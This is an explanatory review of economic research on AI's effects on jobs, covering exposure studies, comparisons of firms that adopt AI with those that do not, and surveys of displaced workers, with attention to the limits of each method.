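Studies of workers of all ages mostly find little effect from AI. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was common at work. It found no relation between measures of AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. The researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes 33 months of broad stability.

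*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is probably small, though it may be partly responsible for a difficult job market for new graduates. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

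Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers either. They did find that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, although the drop was barely statistically significant.

These results are consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of ADP's sample, so a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment in exposed occupations by less than 2 percent. Unemployment is also a poor measure of reduced hiring. The survey records unemployed people's last occupation, which graduates who have never had a job lack. Some graduates also give up looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed.

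### What a null result rules out

A study that finds no clear decline may be unable to detect one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point in the most exposed quarter of workers. That quarter is roughly 40 million people, so a rise just below the threshold would mean nearly 400,000 more people unemployed at any one time. If each spell of unemployment lasted three months, that would be about 1.6 million more spells a year.

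In a second paper, Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask whether the null results exclude even a rather extreme case, in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into lower employment. Surveys suggest that US workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent. Each hour of use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour. The calibration assumes that employment in occupation $o$ changes by

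$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,D\,u_o$$

where $u_o$ is the occupation's observed exposure, $D$ converts exposure into the share of work time that people spend using AI, and $q$ is the fall in log employment per unit of AI time. If employers convert all the saved time into lower employment, $q$ is 0.36.

Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the Current Population Survey up to early 2026. The confidence interval for the change in employment in exposed occupations, relative to others, runs from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 8 percent. This implies an upper bound of 0.39 for $q$. Because that is above the benchmark of 0.36, the null result does not rule out the extreme case, which would have reduced relative employment by only about 4.5 percent. A second comparison, modelled on a study by Bharat Chandar, gave a bound of 0.45, which is also above its benchmark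 of 0.35.

This is not evidence that employers cut that many jobs, and the point estimate was a slight rise. The Budget Lab bound is also close to its benchmark, so somewhat better data could change the answer. Removing earlier trends lowered the bound to between 0.37 and 0.39, and one version was below the benchmark until Meng and Chen reran it with far more simulations.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

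- **Time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure.** Across 22 broad occupation groups, it rose only about a quarter as steeply. If that also holds for detailed occupations, the employment data exclude even less.
- **Every occupation responds in the same way.** A single $q$ can't describe an economy in which customer service shrinks and software development grows.
- **Exposure is unrelated to other trends, and AI does not affect other occupations.** These are the same conditions that every exposure comparison needs.
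- **The surveys of AI use and of employment describe similar workers.** Meng and Chen also chose some of their rules after seeing the results.

The benchmark counts the time that workers say they save while using AI, so it is not an upper limit on the jobs that AI could eliminate. If an insurer's software settles claims without a handler, no worker reports the time saved.

### A checklist for exposure studies

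| Question | What an exposure study can show | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Has employment in exposed occupations fallen behind? | Yes, relative to other occupations | Whether the exposed group shrank or the others grew |
| Did AI cause the gap? | Only if the groups would otherwise have kept pace | Trends from well before 2020, past recessions, and results with and without education |
| Does the answer depend on the score? | Yes, if the study tries several | At least one score from task ratings and one from actual use |
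| Did people lose jobs, or did employers stop hiring? | Only with data on hires and separations | How the study counts short jobs, and whether it includes firms that closed |
| Did the employers involved use AI? | No | Surveys, software records or other evidence of adoption |
| What did displaced workers lose? | No | Records that follow the same people after their jobs end |
| Does "no clear effect" mean no harm? | Only if the confidence interval excludes harm large enough to matter | The smallest effect the study could detect, converted into a number of jobs |

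## Reading studies that compare AI adopters with non-adopters

Exposure scores do not show which employers use AI, so some researchers observe adoption directly and compare, say, claims handlers at insurers that use AI with those at insurers that don't. Exposure is a poor guide to adoption. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, found that exposure alone accounts for 14 percent of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. Their model, which also includes workers' pay and productivity and the cost of using AI, accounts for almost 60 percent.

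Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters introduces a problem because employers choose whether to adopt, and those that do were often already doing better. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) looked at the spending of 21,559 US firms. The median firm that went on to buy AI had grown by 6.0 percent in the previous year, compared with 1.6 percent for the median firm that did not. Venture capital had funded 34 percent of the adopters and under 10 percent of the others.

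### Danish workers and workplaces

The most detailed adopter study comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed the latest survey, in late 2024. Only about 22 percent of those invited responded, but the economists randomly varied the reward for taking part and found no sign that including more reluctant people would have changed the results. They linked the answers to monthly official records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

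About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6 percent banned it. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Similar employers therefore often made different choices, which makes comparing adopters with non-adopters more credible. However, managers may have had reasons for their choices that don't appear in the register data.

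Humlum and Vestergaard compared individual workers who used chatbots with non-users whose employers did not encourage use. After adjusting for occupation, age, sex and experience, users earned 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent more if it did not. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT and have not widened since. After adjusting for users' slightly faster earnings growth before ChatGPT, the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. Without that adjustment, the limit is 3 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved over an hour a day, had no detectable change in earnings.

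They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. Again, the estimates rule out effects on total hours of more than 2 percent. Incumbent workers at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, whom the registers follow even after they leave, did not lose hours relative to incumbents at the other workplaces.

Young people's employment had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, much as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers at workplaces that encouraged them. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that a fall of that size at 43 percent of workplaces would lower the overall share by 0.14 points. That is nearly a quarter of the actual fall, which was about 0.6 points from a share of around 8 percent, though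 they describe it as "at most a small fraction" of the decline. The calculation also assumes that AI had no effect at the other 57 percent of workplaces.

Occupational switching was the only outcome that changed. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently moved into it. Chatbots may help people enter new kinds of work, or people may use chatbots more when they are new to a job. The two groups had similar trends before November 2022, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, since someone who switched in 2020 was no longer new when chatbots arrived. Users who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, but this doesn't measure the effect of chatbots, because people often change occupation for better pay.

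### How much the Danish results rule out

The data end before AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, came into wide use. Of the workers who used chatbots, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A claims handler who saves an hour a day can adjust this way, but that won't be possible if an agent takes over the whole job.

Workers in the comparison workplaces also used AI. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use but provided no tools or training, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. The study therefore compares workplaces with more use to workplaces with less, which dilutes any effect. If only daily use affected hours, a limit of 2 percent on the effect per workplace would correspond to a limit of about 18 percent per daily user, because the share of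 daily users differed by only 11 points.

Comparing users with non-users avoids this dilution, but it leaves out many of the people AI might have displaced. Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The sample therefore excludes any support agent who lost a job to a chatbot in 2023 and never found similar work, as well as any call centre that had already closed.

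The analysis of incumbents is better suited to finding displaced workers, but a small average effect can hide large losses for a few people, as in the earlier example of 1,000 incumbents. Humlum and Vestergaard also rule out effects on monthly job creation and destruction larger than 0.5 percent of employment. Half a percent a month is about 6 percent a year, so an effect within this limit could still mean more extra departures than the 4 percent in that example. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on the average worker by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence that they displaced nobody.

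### US firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, updated May 2026) found a large fall in junior employment at US adopters in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They count a firm as an adopter if, by March 2025, it had posted at least one job advert for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these adverts, they searched almost 200 million by keyword, then used a language model to discard false matches. They tracked employment using online career profiles of about 65 million workers from the data company Revelio Labs.

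Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so. When the economists measured time from each firm's first integrator advert instead, the fall in junior employment reached 8 percent after eight quarters.

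The fall in junior employment came from adopters hiring far fewer juniors. The juniors they already had became less likely to leave than those at other firms. The result is therefore evidence about people who are never hired, and it doesn't support the idea that adopters were laying off junior staff.

Some findings suggest that AI is the cause. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 percent more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' adverts for junior jobs after 2023, but not in their adverts for senior ones.

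Selection is still a concern. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affects both equally, and still found a fall of about 9 percent. But any hiring freeze affects juniors more than seniors, partly because firms keep promoting juniors without replacing them. They also adjusted for changes that affected juniors across a whole industry, and found no sign that juniors at adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates. Neither check accounts for a hiring freeze at firms that hired too many people in 2021 and also happened to be keen on AI.

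Junior hiring also began to fall surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do junior workers' tasks later, but cannot test this with their data. If employers expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

### US firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian and colleagues also used Revelio's profiles, but found that junior employment rose at the firms spending most on AI. They identified adopters from card and bill payments processed by Ramp, a financial software company. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which a firm spent at least $100 on AI, and compared adopters with firms that adopted later and went on to spend similar amounts per employee.

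Over the first two years, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee had on average an estimated 10 percent more staff, and 12 percent more entry-level staff, than they would otherwise have had. The other adopters had no detectable change in either number, although the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point.

AI is unlikely to have caused all of this growth. The heavy spenders paid about $34 per employee a month for AI, yet their estimated gain in headcount reached 57 percent by the end of the second year, with a wide margin of error. They were small firms, with 27 employees on average. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same few months, and comparing it with later adopters does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the money. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders'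 headcount already differed significantly from the comparison firms' path. The economists work for Ramp and Revelio, which have a commercial interest in the data.

Headcounts leave out freelancers too. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens used Ramp's records to study firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT. These firms spent less on freelancers and adopted AI more intensively, spending about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. A firm could therefore replace outside workers with AI while its own payroll grew.

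### Why the results for junior workers differ

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as adoption | Employer encourages chatbot use | Employer advertises for an AI integrator | Employer pays for AI three months running |
| How many adopted | 43% of workplaces | 3.7% of firms, with 16% of jobs | 26% of firms |
| Who counts as junior | Early-career workers | People in junior positions | People in junior positions |
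| Data end | December 2024 | Early 2025 | February 2026 |
| Change in junior employment | None detected | −9% | +12% at heavy spenders, none detected at others |

The Danish and US job-advert results conflict if the two studies measured the same thing. A 9 percent fall in the size of a group that makes up 8 percent of staff would lower its share by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the change that Humlum and Vestergaard rule out.

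The studies define adoption differently, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Suppose one in ten of the Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots was also redesigning its work around AI, and employed 9 percent fewer young people as a result. If the rest had no change, the average fall would be 0.9 percent, far too small for the Danish study to detect. Workplaces that combined encouragement with their own chatbot and staff training also had no detectable fall, but those steps are a smaller commitment than hiring someone to integrate AI.

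The types of firm also differ. Based on the figures in the table, US firms advertising for integrators had about five times as many staff as other firms, while in Denmark an employer's size was unrelated to whether it encouraged chatbot use. The Danish sample also includes teachers, whose employers are unlikely to replace them with a chatbot.

National differences may matter. For example, American technology firms may have had more pandemic-era hiring to reverse. Employment law is not an obvious explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard describe hiring and firing costs in Denmark as similar to those in the United States. Timing cannot explain much, since the two datasets end within a few months of each other.

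### Exposed workers and their colleagues

Chequer and colleagues linked US tax records to a Census Bureau survey. They compared workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with less exposed coworkers at the same firm, before and after it adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, rather than comparing adopters with non-adopters. The exposed workers' wages grew 2 to 3 percent faster after adoption, and they were no more likely to have very low earnings, which the economists used as a sign of layoff.

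The exposed workers would appear to gain even if AI lowered their wages, as long as it lowered their colleagues' wages more. The wage results also exclude anyone who earned nothing for a whole year.

Despite the average gain, exposed workers at adopters that were shedding staff had a relative wage loss of roughly 6 to 7 percent two years after adoption. This doesn't show that AI caused the losses, since a firm may shrink for other reasons and exposed workers may suffer most when it does. In the survey, 83 percent of firms using AI said that it had not changed the size of their workforce, 10 percent that it had increased it and 6 percent that it had reduced it. These firms mostly used older kinds of AI, so the findings may not apply to chatbots or agents.

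### Four objections to adopter studies

Chandar and Klein Teeselink discuss the weaknesses of adopter studies in a 2026 working paper, *AI and Labor Around the World*. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise them, adoption is not random, researchers measure it poorly, employers may respond to AI before they adopt it, and AI may also affect non-adopters.

The Danish workplace comparison deals best with non-random adoption, because similar employers made different choices and their employment had moved together beforehand. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) instead predicted European firms' adoption from the adoption rates of similar US firms, so that a European firm's own circumstances would not drive the result. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. This method works only if the US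 adoption rates are unrelated to other reasons for European firms to grow. For example, the estimates would still be biased if software firms were booming on both continents.

Every study measures adoption imperfectly. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers directly, so they captured unofficial use, but they do not know when each person started. Kharazian and colleagues know the month in which firms spent money on AI, but they miss free chatbots and anything a firm pays for outside Ramp. Hosseini and Lichtinger miss firms that adopt AI without posting a job for an AI integrator. They argue that this makes their estimate too small, which is correct if the missed adopters also cut junior hiring.

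None of the studies deals well with anticipation. If insurers cancel trainee jobs because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet, junior employment falls at adopters and non-adopters alike. The Danish comparison would then show no effect even if AI caused the whole decline. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this bias and list such hiring freezes among the possible causes of the fall in young people's employment. The same behaviour could explain the US result if the firms that advertise for integrators expect the most from AI.

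Effects on non-adopters are easier to rule out for workers as a whole than for young people. In Denmark, 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the 11 exposed occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at 20 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that adopters can affect other employers' workers only if something changes at the adopters first. This argument is reasonable for total hours and earnings, but young people's employment fell, and a comparison between employers cannot detect a cause that affected all employers.

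Studies of whole industries or regions include non-adopters too. Bick, Blandin and Deming found no clear relation between an industry's AI adoption and changes in its employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll data do not identify adopters, found a difference between US states. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. AI may have caused this difference, but the states that use Claude most may also have more technology firms that were cutting back anyway.

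## First evidence on workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

The adopter studies measure what happens at firms that use AI, but none identifies the workers who lost their jobs and tracks what happened to them afterward. The first evidence on these workers comes from the Displaced Worker Supplement, the household survey behind the official US displacement figures. Economists at Goldman Sachs used it to compare people displaced from AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers, and found that the exposed group was faring worse. A smaller survey, which asked people whether they blamed AI for losing their jobs, found the opposite.

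### The January 2026 survey

Everyone who reports a displacement in the survey then describes the job they lost. According to *HouseholdBench* (2026), which uses the answers to test how well language models predict people's pay, the records include the reason for the loss and its timing, the old occupation and industry, tenure, any advance notice, and weekly pay then and now. A single interview therefore allows a before-and-after comparison. But people describe the old job from memory, and their current situation is always measured in January, whether they lost the job three years or three weeks earlier.

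The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million people displaced between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Of the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1 percent were working again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were out of the labour force. The re-employment rate had hardly changed in two years.

These totals show no obvious effect of AI. Among long-serving workers, 69.2 percent of those displaced from sales and office jobs were working again, as were 65.3 percent of managers and professionals and 65.3 percent of production and transport workers. These differences are within the survey's margin of error. But the groups are broad. They combine receptionists with car salespeople, and people displaced in 2025 with people displaced in 2023, when AI could do much less.

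Pay after displacement looks worse than it did two years earlier. About 49 percent of long-tenured workers who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent. These figures include workers displaced from all kinds of jobs, not only AI-exposed ones, and appear not to be adjusted for inflation. Prices and wages rose unusually fast in 2021–23, so workers then could match their old pay in dollars but not in purchasing power.

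### What Goldman found

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei analyzed more than 15,000 people in the survey who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Goldman sells research to investors and raises money for technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new work. They were also roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs.

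The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and over and about three weeks for those under 35. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning.

Older workers do worse after any kind of displacement. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which uses the same survey, re-employed older workers kept about 74 percent of their former pay, compared with 92 percent for prime-age workers and 95 percent for young ones. Goldman's comparison removes some of this age gap, since it measures extra weeks relative to other displaced workers. But if older workers normally take 20 weeks to find a job and younger ones take 12, then five extra weeks for the older group and three for the younger are both a 25 percent delay, and AI exposure has hurt the two groups equally, measured proportionally.

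### Forty years of earlier technologies

Mei described the new effects as "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies, which he had studied with Jessica Rindels. Their study, published in April, followed more than 20,000 Americans in two long-running surveys, one of people born in the 1950s and 1960s and one of people born in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). Mei and Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, and treated people who lost jobs in them as displaced by technology.

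These workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and when they found one, their pay had fallen by over 3 percent more. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved into more routine jobs. Wallace adds in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that they were slower to buy homes and build up savings. Younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half as large as those of the rest.

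The 10-point figure is probably too high, because a comparison group that never loses a job makes losses look larger, as Krolikowski showed. The 5-point difference between the two displaced groups is more reliable. Mei and Rindels also found that people who retrained within three years had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade, but retraining may not be the cause, since people who enrol may be more determined or better off than those who don't.

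The April and October results are oddly similar. The April study chose occupations because they had shrunk, so people displaced from them were bound to find few openings. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* describes another Goldman report, from October 2026, on 25 occupations that technology hit especially hard, such as photo processors and file clerks. Employment in them fell by an average of about 25 percent in five years. By contrast, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew slightly in the ADP payroll data. Either displaced workers can fare badly well before their occupation shrinks, as Braxton and Taska found with new software requirements, or something other than AI explains the October result.

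### A year that had not yet passed

Among workers displaced since 2025, only those laid off at the very start of that year had been out of their old job for twelve months when interviewed. Someone laid off in June 2025 had been out for seven months. How Goldman arrived at a one-year figure is important but unclear.

A study could use only people who lost their jobs around January 2025, but there would be very few of them. The survey samples one household in 2,200, so the 7.4 million displaced workers correspond to about 3,400 people in the survey. Suppose 1,200 of these lost their jobs in 2025, spread evenly over the year, and a quarter had AI-exposed jobs. The January group would then have 25 exposed workers and 75 others. If around 30 percent of each group were unemployed, the 95% confidence interval around a 10-point gap in their unemployment rates would run from about −11 to +31 points.

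Using everyone displaced in 2025 narrows the interval to between 4 and 16 points, without adjusting for the survey's complex design. But unemployment is then measured an average of six months after displacement, and differences in when the two groups lost their jobs could explain the whole gap. If every displaced worker has a 10 percent chance of finding a job each month, 59 percent are still out of work after five months and 48 percent after seven. If the exposed workers lost their jobs in August and the others in June, the exposed group would look 11 points worse off even though its prospects were identical. Correcting for this requires the month of each job loss, but *Too fast to adjust* dates losses in this survey only by year.

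Goldman may also have used data on people displaced in 2023 and 2024. This would solve the follow-up problem, because they had been out of their old jobs for long enough, but it would include many layoffs from before most employers used AI. Goldman could instead have used a statistical model to extrapolate from the first few months, which assumes that people who have been out of work for eight months find jobs at a predictable rate.

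The difference between the age groups is less certain than the overall gap. If individual search times have a standard deviation of 20 weeks, and each age group has 150 exposed workers and 450 others, the two-week difference has a margin of error of about five weeks.

Memory errors also affect the data. People may forget losing a job if they found another within two weeks, and they often guess how many weeks they were out of work. This has little effect on comparisons between exposed and other workers if both groups forget at the same rate, but it makes comparisons between recent and older job losses less reliable.

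### What exposure picks up

Goldman classified people by the job they lost, not by why they lost it. The earlier calculation for wrong labels can be run backwards here. Suppose, as in that example, AI caused 25 percent of the layoffs from exposed jobs and 5 percent of the others. If only layoffs that AI caused lead to longer searches, the extra search time they cause must be

$$\Delta = \frac{1\text{ month}}{0.25-0.05} = 5\text{ months}$$

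By the same arithmetic, those workers would be 50 percentage points more likely to be unemployed after a year. Effects that large are hard to believe, so if Goldman's gaps are real, most of the extra difficulty must also affect people from exposed occupations whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI.

AI could still be responsible if employers generally need less of the work these people do. But according to the October report that Zhao describes, only 23 percent of US establishments had made AI part of any routine work. Large employers may be more likely to have done so, in which case the share of jobs affected could be higher.

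Weak demand for technology workers is the obvious alternative explanation. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although their unemployment claims data have important gaps. California, for example, reported no claimants from management occupations in 54 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025. The displacement survey provides some evidence against this explanation. Long-serving workers displaced from the information industry, which includes software publishers, had a re-employment rate of 76.8 percent, well above average and higher than two years earlier. However, many programmers work in other industries.

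The re-employment rate among long-serving workers displaced from government fell to 57.8 percent. Many of them had held the kinds of office jobs that score high on AI exposure, so large government layoffs could make exposed workers as a whole look worse off.

Other economic shocks could have hidden an effect of AI. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* attributes the hiring slowdown of late 2025 to tariff uncertainty and lower immigration. Tariffs probably hurt manufacturers more than insurers. If so, they made it harder for the comparison group to find work, and Goldman's gap between the two groups understates any effect of AI.

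Office workers may always have taken longer to find a new job than cooks or builders. If people displaced from the same occupations in 2017 and 2019 were already 4 percentage points more likely to be unemployed afterwards, only 6 of the 10 points are new. Goldman's sample goes back to 2016, which is early enough to check this.

Finally, all the comparison workers had lost jobs too, so the October result would not change if displacement had become more costly for everybody.

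### People who blame AI

For a 2026 American Sociological Association paper, researchers surveyed 1,000 US workers who had lost a job in the past five years and asked what part AI had played. People in computer science occupations, people in cities and people who knew a lot about AI were more likely to blame it. Those who blamed AI were also more likely than the other workers to have found a new job, and they found it sooner.

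This need not conflict with Goldman's result, because the two methods pick out different people. An exposure score selects people by occupation, whatever the reason for their layoff, while a question about blame tends to select people who follow AI closely. With invented figures for 1,000 displaced workers:

| | Number | AI-exposed job | Blames AI | Weeks to a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers in cities | 50 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
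| Other office workers | 350 | Yes | No | 24 |
| Everyone else | 600 | No | No | 18 |

The 400 people from exposed jobs take 22.5 weeks on average to find new work, 4.5 weeks longer than everyone else. The 50 who blame AI take 12 weeks, about 8 weeks less than the other 950. A researcher using the first comparison would report that AI displacement delays re-employment by about a month, and one using the second would report that it speeds re-employment up, but neither comparison measures the effect of AI.

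Goldman's April study makes this explanation more plausible, since urban and college-educated workers also recovered better from job losses to earlier technologies. Workers' answers may also depend on how their job search went. Someone who has found a good job may find it easier to say that AI took the old one, while someone still searching may blame the economy or a former boss. Comparing people who do and don't blame AI within the same occupation, city and month of job loss would remove much of the difference between the groups, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the job search on their answers.

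### A better analysis with existing data

No academic study appears to have linked layoffs from AI-exposed jobs to administrative earnings records yet. The closest studies analyze outcomes by occupation or industry. Chen and colleagues averaged unemployment and earnings by occupation in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey that the displacement questions are part of, and Meng and Chen used public employment data.

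The same monthly survey can be used to follow individuals for a year. Households take part for four months, drop out for eight and return for another four, so about half of those interviewed in January 2026 had also been interviewed in January 2025. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Take everyone who had a job in January 2025 and was interviewed again a year later. Their occupation was recorded while they still held the job, and the sample includes people who kept theirs.
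2. Use the displacement questions to find out who lost a job in between, and why.
3. Score the January 2025 occupations for AI exposure, using one measure based on task ratings and one based on actual use, both chosen in advance.
4. Within exposed occupations, compare displaced workers with those who kept their jobs. Do the same in other occupations and subtract, as in the triple comparison described earlier.
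5. Repeat this for 2017–18, 2019–20 and 2023–24, to see whether the gap is new.
6. Rerun everything without computer occupations, and then without government workers.

This would supply the missing comparison group and much of the missing history, but the estimates would still be imprecise. With 150 exposed displaced workers and 450 others, the margin of error on a difference in unemployment is about 8 or 9 percentage points, even before the further subtractions. The survey also returns to addresses rather than people, so it loses anyone who moved after a layoff. The Census Bureau could fix this by linking respondents to quarterly wage reports, much as Flaaen and colleagues did with another survey. The link would also date each job loss to the quarter and show later earnings, including quarters with no earnings.

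Comparing workers by the reason they give for losing their jobs allows one more test. In the 2026 survey, 32.6 percent of long-serving displaced workers had lost their jobs because their workplace closed or moved, and 44.4 percent because their employer abolished their position. Workplaces seldom close because of AI. If workers from exposed occupations struggle just as much after a closure as after their position is abolished, the cause is weaker demand for their skills, whether due to AI or something else. If they struggle only after their position is abolished, the cause is more likely to be something about those layoffs, such as which workers managers chose to let go.
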